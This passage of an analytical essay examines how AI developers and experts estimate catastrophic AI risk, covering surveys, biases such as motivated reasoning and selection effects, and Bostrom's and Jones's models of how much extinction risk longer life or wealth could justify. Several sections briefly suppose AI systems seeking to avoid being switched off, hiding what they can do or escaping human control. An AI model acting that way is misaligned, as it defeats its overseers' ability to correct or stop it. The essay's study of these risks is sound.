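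Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints about the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions never explained how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and she suspected that people keen to be heard were more likely to answer. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had taken money from funders who support effective altruism and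 campaigns about existential risk.

About one in seven of the people invited took part. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which suggests the sample wasn't badly skewed on traits they could observe, such as seniority. But within each group, people who worried about AI may still have been more willing to answer a survey about it. Katja Grace told Scientific American that it was worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She also said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against that concern.

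Other surveys have produced lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019 in which the median AI researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance. In another, from 2022, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Amodei's and Musk's estimates are higher than the median in all these groups. If they underestimate the danger, most of their colleagues underestimate it even more.

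### Looking for bias without a right answer

An insurer who puts the chance of a house fire at 1% a year can check that estimate against thousands of houses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that AI catastrophe has no such record, and that no standard method exists for estimating its probability. Even a disaster wouldn't prove a 5% estimate wrong, since events with a 5% chance do happen.

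We can still examine how people arrive at their estimates. If a developer lowers her estimate of the chance of losing control when she hears about a new benefit of AI, or if she looks much harder for flaws in bad news than in good news, her reasoning is faulty whatever the true chance is.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the guests' 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable, but differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Hope can sustain beliefs of this kind for a long time, because no measurement will contradict them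 soon, but so can fear. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers think as they do.

A survey of 111 AI experts comes closer to showing wishful thinking. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked them when people should build general AI and how far they agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 3.4 among those who wanted general AI soon and 1.8 among those who wanted it never built. Both wishful thinking and sound reasoning would produce this pattern. Wanting general AI soon could make people more confident in an off switch, even though the wish has no bearing on whether the switch works, but people who are already confident in it also have less reason to wait.

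Field suggests ignorance as a third explanation. Of the experts in the survey, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means to them, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas. Causation could also run the other way, since people read more about what worries them. The survey also provides little evidence about the companies building general AI, because only one in ten of those invited replied, and about 18 of the respondents worked in industry. The industry respondents were slightly less confident in the off switch than the academics were, but more inclined to think that people overstate catastrophic risks.

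### Does a great benefit make a danger look smaller?

The affect heuristic is the tendency to judge risk and benefit by one overall feeling, so that what seems useful also seems safe. In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported that people who thought a technology very beneficial tended to think it carried little risk, while those who thought it risky saw little benefit. These judgements were related to how favourably people felt about the technology in general. Yet among technologies in common use, the dangerous ones may well be more useful than average, because society has good reason to tolerate a dangerous technology only if it is also very useful.

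Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and a colleague tested this explanation in 2000. In one experiment they made some people answer quickly, on the theory that hurried people rely more on feeling, and the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit became stronger. In another they told people about only the risk or only the benefit of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. People who learned that the benefit was high tended to judge the risk to be lower, although they had learned nothing about the risk. The second experiment matters more here because it shows a belief about benefit changing a belief about risk.

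The founder who wants to cure her father's disease could make the same mistake. As she reads about promising drugs that AI has helped to design, she feels better about AI, and her estimate of the chance of losing control gradually falls from 10% towards 2%. But these drugs are no evidence of whether people could restrain a system far more intelligent than themselves, and the AI that helped to design them may well have been narrow.

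Hassabis seems to expect the public to reason in this way. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) summarises an interview Hassabis gave to the Wall Street Journal in October 2026. He thinks the best way to get ordinary people to accept AI is to let it cure major diseases, and that abstract fears will collapse once patients recover thanks to drugs designed by AI. He may be right about how people will react, but they would then be calmer about superintelligence because of evidence about medicine. His remarks don't show that he makes the same inference himself, but he apparently sees nothing wrong with it.

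### How experts and the public weigh AI's risks

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues looked for the inverse link in judgements of AI. They wrote 71 short scenarios for the next ten years, ranging from AI that drives cars to AI that destroys humanity. 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public each rated a random 15 scenarios on how likely they were, how risky they would be for them personally, how useful they would be, and how positive or negative they would be overall. The table gives the main results, with ratings on a scale from −100 to 100.

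| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 19 | 35 |
| Average benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Average overall value | −4 | −20 |
| Correlation between risk and benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Weight of benefit relative to risk in the overall judgement | 3.2 times | 1.95 times |
| Likelihood that humans can no longer control AI | −24 | 18 |
| Overall value of that scenario | −51 | −46 |

Experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. Brauner and colleagues used a regression to estimate the weight of each, meaning how much the overall judgement changes with one when the other stays the same. Among experts, the weight was 0.62 for benefit and −0.20 for risk, a ratio of about 3.2. Among the public, it was 0.70 for benefit and −0.36 for risk, a ratio of 1.95. The experts' ratio was higher because they gave much less weight to risk, since they gave no more weight to benefit than the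 public did.

The affect heuristic doesn't explain this finding. If experts let the benefits of AI reassure them about its risks more than other people do, the inverse link between perceived benefit and perceived risk should be stronger among experts, but it was much weaker. Differences in perceived benefit account for about 9% of the variation in perceived risk among the experts (the square of 0.30) and about 41% among the public. The experts were apparently better at thinking of AI as both useful and dangerous, but they gave the danger less weight, which could reflect their values rather than a mistake about the odds.

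It could also result from how people understood the question about risk. The experts gave a risk of 31 to AI destroying humanity and 74 to AI knowing everything about them. Hardly anyone would choose extinction over a loss of privacy, so the ratings must have reflected how unlikely the experts thought extinction was. Because such a rating mixes how bad something is with how likely it is, we can't tell clearly which of the two the experts discounted.

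The experts thought humans were less likely to lose control of AI than the public did, but thought it would be slightly worse if it happened. So these experts disagreed with the public about the probability of losing control but agreed that it would matter. The figures are rough, because each expert rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so only about 25 can have rated this one. The gap also doesn't show which group is wrong, since films about robots may have led the public to overestimate the risk.

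Academics are also an imperfect stand-in for the people building general AI. Of the 119 experts, 77 came from Germany, half had worked on AI for five years or less, and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of it. Brauner and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts and published email addresses. Probably few of the experts had a fortune that depended on general AI or had left another career because they hoped it would cure a disease. Frontier developers have more to hope for and more to gain, which might make them more likely to discount the danger. But they have also thought far more about superintelligence, and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% suggests that some of them see much more danger than the typical academic does.

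### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards the conclusion one wants rather than the accurate one. It needn't involve lying. A builder might accept a comforting argument if it is plausible but demand stronger evidence for an alarming one. If she does this every time, even a slight difference in standards can lead her far from the truth without any single large mistake.

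Yoshua Bengio has said that something like this happened to him. In 2023, after ChatGPT changed his mind about how soon powerful AI might arrive, he wrote that he had known the arguments about its dangers for years but had not taken them seriously. He thought one reason was the common wish to feel good about one's work.

This is the most direct testimony we have, from one of the people who made modern AI possible. But Bengio was explaining an attitude he had already given up, and people who change their minds often describe their former selves as blind. A simpler explanation is also possible, because someone who thought the danger was forty years away could neglect it without wishful thinking. According to Grace and colleagues, researchers in 2022 gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and a year later they had moved that date to 2047.

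The same temptation arises when a company judges its own product. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) refer to the "inevitable blindspots" of developers who assess their own systems, and recommend that outsiders try to find flaws in the argument. They assume these blind spots rather than measure them, but they show how easily a small one could matter. In the part of a safety case they examined, about the misuse of AI for hacking, seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident that all seven held, a developer had to be 99.3% confident in each, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

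Suppose a developer is 99.3% confident in each of the seven components, and an unbiased judge would be only 97% confident. The difference is hard to notice in any one component, but the unbiased judge would be only 81% confident that all seven are right, so the chance that something is wrong would be 19% rather than 5%. This assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them does. A better argument would have several routes to the same conclusion.

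Critics accuse Amodei in particular of motivated reasoning. In *Full speed ahead!*, haggstrom, a writer on AI risk who credits Amodei with speaking openly about it, says he is highly motivated to press on, "probably more so by glory and ambition" than by money. The main evidence is Amodei's answer to the argument from instrumental convergence, where he writes that people who don't build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat stories turn out to be wrong. In reply, haggstrom says that Amodei asks readers to trust his experience without telling them what he learned from it. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

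Amodei may have good reasons that he can't publish or fit into an essay, so the missing argument doesn't prove that he is biased. But the omission matters because he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The value of that promise depends on how readily he would change his mind, and he has about as strong a reason not to as anyone. If nobody can make AI safe, he stands to lose both the cures he has worked towards and his company's enormous value.

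His hope and his wealth both give him a reason to hold the same belief, so we can't tell from his case which of them affects it. The Maes-Garreau law predicts that forecasts of human-level AI will cluster around the end of the forecaster's life, but they don't, which is a small sign against the influence of hope. However, people who are realistic about when AI will arrive could still be wishful about its danger.

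### What one company adds to the danger

A developer can be right about the overall risk of losing control but wrong about how her own company changes it, which is what should guide her decisions. Suppose a founder correctly estimates the risk at 20% with her company in the race. She believes it would be 22% without her company, because it is more careful than the others and they copy its methods. If the risk without it would really be 18%, because her company also speeds everyone up, then her company is increasing the risk.

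Hope and self-regard can most easily sway developers when they judge whether their own company makes AI safer. Amodei argues that AI as a whole is less dangerous because Anthropic exists. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates join because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead "accelerates the field".

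Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger. The evidence for the good effect comes from a man who has a strong interest in finding it. He sees that effect whenever he recruits someone, but he may not hear about rivals who work faster because of Anthropic, since they have no reason to tell him.

Other founders have also reached the flattering conclusion that they would be the most careful builders. OpenAI's founders mistrusted Google, and Anthropic's mistrusted OpenAI. They can't all have been right. Each group might have improved on the company it mistrusted, but the field now has more competitors than if they had all stayed where they were.

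### Why the people who go ahead may be those who guessed low

Developers as a group could underestimate the danger even if none of them were biased. Suppose that 100 people could each start a company to build general AI, and that the true chance of losing control is 10%. Each of them studies the evidence honestly. The evidence is poor, so their estimates vary:

| Estimate | People |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10 |
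| 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 40 |
| 15% | 20 |
| 18% | 10 |

The group's average estimate is 10%, which is correct. Suppose each person will go ahead only if she puts the danger below 6%. Then 30 people go ahead, and their average estimate is 4%. Anyone who surveyed these builders would find that they underestimated the danger by more than half, although none of them had reasoned badly and hope had played no part.

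One person is enough to start a company, even if everyone else holds back. If five people decide separately, and each has a 30% chance of estimating the risk low enough to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. A builder can partly correct for it by asking why so many equally well-informed people have held back. In this example, anyone who used the group's average estimate instead of her own would hold back too.

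A strong hope can make builders as a group less likely to underestimate the danger. Suppose that half of the people at each level want a cure so badly that they will accept any danger below 16%. Then 45 of these 50 go ahead, along with 15 of the others. There are now twice as many builders, and their average estimate is about 8%, nearly twice as high as before. They are more realistic as a group because some of them know that the danger is considerable and accept it.

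The second version seems to fit Amodei and Musk better, since their published estimates of the risk are higher than most researchers'. People also started companies because they were worried, which selects for high estimates. Selection of optimists may better describe the people who join later. In the 2023 survey, 42% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and employees at a company that hired mostly from this group would seldom hear a colleague express doubt.

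Selection also continues after people join. If five members of a ten-person team put the chance of losing control at 5% and the other five put it at 20%, the average is 12.5%. If three of the more worried members resign, the average falls to 9.3%, even though no one has changed their mind. Those who remain may take the calmer mood as a sign that things are going better.

### What developers know and what their critics want

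Amodei's remark about people who don't build AI is partly right. Developers see models before anyone else, and they have watched many confident predictions about AI behaviour fail. In Field's survey, the people most concerned about AI were slightly less familiar with the practical side of machine learning, while those least concerned knew least about safety research. So each side has some grounds for calling the other ignorant. Hubinger knows both the models and the safety research, so he is hard to dismiss as ignorant of either. He thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also considers the current risks low.

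Experience with present models may not carry over to future ones. A developer who has restrained every system so far has learned more about systems that people can restrain than about one that might hide what it can do.

Critics also have motives that could make their estimates of the danger too high, just as hope could make developers' estimates too low. An organisation that campaigns about the dangers of AI will find it easier to raise money if people are frightened, and someone who has given up a well-paid job because of the danger would be unhappy to learn that it was small.

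Some critics think that developers exaggerate the danger. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that talk of a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. If so, a high p(doom) is partly advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. But such advertising is risky. When Hubinger published his estimate, The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that it could complicate Anthropic's coming share sale. Investors paid a record sum in November, so the warning seems to have done the sale little harm, but Hubinger couldn't have known that in September.

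Amodei makes a different accusation against his own industry, saying in an interview that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). If he is right, some developers understood the danger but played it down in public. A chief executive's reassuring statements would then be weak evidence of what he believes. Disclosure is the remedy for such lies, but it would not help developers who have deceived themselves.

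### Resignations and a delay

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc explains, he thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers inside the companies see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

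If Coxon is right about his colleagues, they don't underestimate the danger. Hubinger publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Coxon left Anthropic, but Hubinger stayed, saying he believed the company was trying its best. So we should be careful about inferring that people who build AI think it is safe.

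Turner, the former DeepMind researcher who puts the danger at one in three, doesn't treat it as fixed either. He said it "depends on what we do next" and urged companies to slow their largest training runs.

Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

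The delay is better evidence than an essay that Amodei thinks the danger justifies some sacrifice, because it gives up part of a lead that Anthropic has spent billions to gain. But he may still underestimate the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for a group of forecasters who welcome the essay but believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and probably an agreement with China. They don't think anyone is just a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. If they are right, six weeks is far too short, and Amodei either underestimates the problem or thinks he can't safely do more alone.

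His essay supports both readings. He says stopping is undesirable partly because he believes AI can be built safely, which is a judgement about the danger. He also says stopping is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which would be reasons to continue even if he thought the danger was very great.

The two readings would be easier to tell apart if someone other than Amodei judged whether his company could build its next model safely. Anthropic has begun to work with independent evaluators, who have much the same access as its employees. This partly follows Barrett and colleagues' recommendation, because the evaluators have less reason to hope for a particular answer. If they concluded that the next model was too dangerous to train, Amodei could stop, say that a rival left him no choice, or explain why the evaluators were mistaken. Only the last response would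 suggest that he underestimates the danger, and only if his explanation were poor.

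## How much risk would longer life justify?

A founder who estimates the danger correctly may still build general AI because she thinks the benefit is worth the risk. How much risk she should accept depends on what she wants. If she wants the people now alive to live as long as possible, simple models imply that she should accept a surprisingly high chance of killing everyone, in some cases well over 50 per cent. If she only wants them to be richer, the same kind of model usually implies a limit of a few per cent. The high figures depend on leaving out future generations and on assuming that AI would lengthen life. The models also don't address whether she has the right to take such a risk on everyone else's behalf.

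### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during a risky operation but will probably die soon without one. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. Bostrom therefore rejects some critics' comparison of building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, because people who refuse to build it are not safe either.

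Bostrom calculates the odds from a person-affecting view, which holds that a decision should be judged only by its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. In practice, he counts the people alive today. On an impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people would also count.

He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (just over 30). He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Someone that age has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. If that chance never rose, they would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Where *p* is the probability of that, launching raises life expectancy if

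(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *p* is below 97.1%. This is the founder's weighing of gains against losses with particular numbers put in. Success adds 1,360 years and failure takes away 40, so the gain is 34 times the loss.

A smaller gain lowers the limit. If success gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, launching would raise life expectancy only if *p* were below 33%. Bostrom's general formula also allows life to become better as well as longer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying now and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch, so that people have 1/*m*₀ or 1/*m*₁ years left on average. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

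*p* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If people would have 60 years left and each year would be twice as good, the limit is 67%.

These limits apply to the chance that everyone dies, not the chance of losing control. Bostrom points out that people might survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals, so the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher than 97%. But the survivors might consider their lives worse than death. The model omits this outcome, and including it would lower the limit.

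### If the 1,400 years may never come

Nobody has yet slowed ageing in humans, so a founder might well doubt that even a successful superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years. If she gave it a 10% chance of doing so, and expected people to have the usual 40 years left otherwise, a successful superintelligence would give people an average of 176 years, and her limit would fall from 97% to 77%. If she gave it only a 1% chance, the average would be 53.6 years and her limit would be 25%.

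The last result should make us suspicious of the method. She is almost sure that AI will not stop ageing, but under the model she should still accept a one-in-four chance of killing everyone, because a 1% chance of 1,400 years counts as 14 years. In a calculation like this, a small chance of an enormous benefit can justify almost anything. Longtermists face the same problem when they count a tiny probability of a vast future population.

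She would accept less risk if she cared less about distant years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom calls "medium", an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 years of life now, and the average of 40 more years she already has is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the shorter one, so the highest risk she would accept falls from 97% to 44%. If she also thinks there is only a 10% chance of the very long life, it falls to 7%.

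People can disagree about whether a careful person should discount her own future in this way. Someone who expects to be alive and well in 300 years may see no reason to care less about those years than about next year, but most of us have never had to plan that far ahead. The answer determines whether the limit is 97% or 44%.

### When to stop waiting

Developers could delay launching superintelligence while safety research reduces the risk, but people would die in the meantime. Bostrom's timing model weighs these deaths against the safety gained. It assumes a constant yearly death rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 = 0.025 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 = 0.0007 after a successful one. It also assumes that safety work reduces the risk *p* at a steady rate *r*.

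To find the best time to launch, we can ask how a short delay of *h* years would change the expected lifespan of someone alive today:

- She lives through the delay, which adds *h* years.
- The risk falls by *r* × *p* × *h*. Surviving the launch is worth 1/*m*₁ years to her, so this adds *r* × *p* × *h* / *m*₁ years.
- She may die during the delay, with probability *m*₀ × *h*, and miss the (1 − *p*) / *m*₁ years she could have expected from launching now.

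She should keep waiting while the gains exceed the loss. Leaving out *h*, which appears in every term, they are equal when

1 + *r* × *p* / *m*₁ = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) / *m*₁.

Multiplying both sides by *m*₁ and solving for *p* gives the risk at which she should stop waiting:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Appendix A of Bostrom's paper gives the answer as a length of time instead. If the risk today is *p*₀, the best time to wait is

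*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

After *t* years the risk will have fallen to *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*). Substituting Bostrom's *t* gives the same stopping risk, so the two rules agree. If safety work achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the stopping risk is 1 − *m*₁/*m*₀, or 97.1%, which matches his simpler model.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, so that *r* = −ln(0.9) = 0.105. The stopping risk is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. If developers launch then, someone alive today has a 79% chance of living until the launch and an 81% chance of surviving it, so her chance of getting the long life is 64%. If they launched immediately, it would be 50%. If they waited 40 years, the launch would be over 99% safe, but her chance would be only 37%, because she would probably have died first.

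So a person who wants the longest possible life would launch while there was still nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The table shows how the answer changes with the speed of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
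| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years where this one gives 31. His formula gives 31, so the 14.3 was probably copied by mistake from the cell beside it.

In this model, slow safety progress is a reason to launch sooner, because waiting achieves little. A founder who learned that safety research was going badly would become more willing to launch, which is the opposite of what most people would want. The advice makes sense only if people now alive have no other way to avoid death and nobody else matters.

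Discounting makes her wait longer. At 3% a year, she waits 11.3 years in the worked example instead of 9.4. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by only 1% a year, she waits 29 years instead of launching immediately. However, if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can make her launch sooner, because she wants the better life to start.

### Fast, then slow

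Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once developers have a system capable of general AI, because they can then study that system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow after the easier problems are solved.

In one of his scenarios, such a system already exists. The risk falls at 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers it to 26%. After that, a 5% yearly improvement is too small to justify the additional deaths and delayed benefits. If the risk starts at 80% or more, the best pause is 6.3 years, and if it starts at 1%, there should be no pause.

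Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they can build general AI, then be ready to pause before using it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Anyone who accepts this advice and agrees with Greg Brockman that OpenAI has more or less reached general AI has a reason to slow down now.

In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is but can test it as they work. They do better to choose a launch date based on the test results than to fix one in advance. They can launch early if the system keeps passing, but should wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that this works only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision in response to the tests.

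He is also wary of pauses in practice. Less scrupulous developers might carry on in secret, governments might exempt military projects, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He is more comfortable with a leading company using up its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that any current lead is only a few months, much less than the 1.3-year pause that would be best in his own scenario.

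The case for hurrying would be much weaker if medicine could slow ageing without general AI. Suppose narrow AI helped raise average remaining life from 40 years to 100. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait would be 17 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 8% instead of 19%. Bostrom acknowledges that such treatments could push the best launch date back considerably. So someone who mainly wants people to live longer has reason to support research on ageing, both because it may succeed and because it would let them wait for safer AI.

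### The old, the young and consent

People with different amounts of time left to live have conflicting interests, which the average doesn't show. The table applies the same rule to each group, again with a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 | 13% | 13 years |

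According to Bostrom, an old woman would be best off if general AI were launched within months, while her granddaughter would be best off waiting 13 years. Poor and unhappy people also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, he says, because they have less to lose. Some philosophers think we should give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and on that view, he argues, the best launch date is probably earlier still.

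This argument assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits. If successful AI gave the long life to only one person in ten, someone with an average chance of getting it would have a limit of 77%, for the same reason as the founder who thought there was a 10% chance that it would exist at all. A developer who was sure of getting it would still have a limit of 97%. Bostrom says people who take part in a successful launch might gain more profit and glory than others, but he leaves that kind of inequality out of his paper.

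Unlike a patient who chooses the risk of heart surgery, a company that launches superintelligence chooses the risk for eight billion people, many of whom might refuse. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom does not mention consent at all. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even Häggström thinks may be too much, so he proposes that developers at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

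Majority consent would be much better than a decision by one company, but it would not remove the problem. If 60% of people voted to accept a one-in-five chance of death for everyone, the other 40% would face that risk without having agreed to it, and so would children too young to vote. Bostrom could answer that waiting is also imposed on people who have not agreed to it, since the old woman may die because her granddaughter's generation preferred to wait. But most people think killing someone is morally different from failing to develop a treatment that might have saved her, and a model that counts only years of life can't represent that difference.

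Bostrom responded to a related complaint in the comments on an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A reader objected that the surgery comparison puts a social planner in charge and ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can help her make it. The same analysis can be useful whoever ought to decide about AI. He added that the processes that actually decide are unlikely to be morally ideal or fully legitimate. His reply is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give the founder permission to act on the result.

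People also may not want what the model assumes they want. haggstrom thinks the average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. This is a guess, but people clearly care about things other than how long they live. The reader who raised the surgery comparison mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world one understands.

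Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes. He argues that the wish to protect our children favours a later launch and the wish to save our parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining it, and that most people already use technology they don't understand. He concedes that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he has not done.

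### People who do not exist yet

Someone who cares about the world continuing after her own death would accept far less risk. Bostrom himself argued this from an impersonal perspective in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because humanity's future could last for billions.

The timing rule takes a similar form on an impersonal view of what is at stake. On that view, new people replace those who die, so the main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. Let *k* be the yearly chance of that. If the future is long enough for a few decades of delay not to matter, the stopping risk is *k* / (*k* + *r*). With *k* at 0.1% and safety work cutting the risk by 10% a year, the founder should wait until the risk is about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes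 about 38 years, by which time most people now alive would be dead. On the person-affecting view, with the same facts about AI, she should launch after 9.4 years at a risk of 19%.

The two papers answer different questions, so they do not contradict each other. In 2003 Bostrom already observed that people who count only existing lives have more reason to hurry. But Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice of which question to answer now. He thinks Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion by saying he was only exploring one perspective, and should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later.

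In his reply to readers, Bostrom says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he accepts it overall. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible and complicated view, so its implications are worth knowing. He also says in the paper that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. However, he calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. A busy policymaker could easily remember the comparison without that condition.

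Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Earlier generations had no technology with a realistic chance of stopping ageing, so gambling would often have been the wrong choice under Bostrom's model. But the example of the founder who thinks that chance is only 1% suggests that the reader has a point. A generation that followed the model would put all its descendants at risk for even a small chance of a very long life.

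A third reader defended the person-affecting view by citing falling birth rates as evidence that most people care mainly about themselves and the families and friends they already have. That may be true, but someone who has no children can still be horrified at the thought that no more will ever be born.

Bostrom says in a footnote that *p* in the model can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Under the model, then, a 90% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 90% of people, and both are acceptable because a tenth of 1,400 years is more than 40. Nearly everyone would call the second plan an atrocity. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

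When a reader raised a case like this, Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only that such risks would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that they are acceptable. He added that there might be reasons to treat killing some of the population differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the outcomes were equally good. This reply is sensible, but the same reasons could apply to a founder who knowingly puts everyone at risk. If an action can be wrong even though it raises life expectancy, she needs another argument for going ahead.

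### Why wealth justifies less risk

General AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk that would justify. In the first of two models, he assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year that people use it. People can stop using it whenever they like. Jones says he made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off.

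The risk worth taking depends on how much people value a year of life compared with what they consume in it. Using estimates for the United States, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption of about $40,000. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but reduces the value of life by 1%. Today that loss equals 6% of consumption, so using AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, they value each year of life more highly relative to extra spending. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

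How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, meaning every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value of a year of life, in years of consumption, is then 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption compared with today. It reaches 10 when people are about 55 times richer (ln(*c*) = 4). At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

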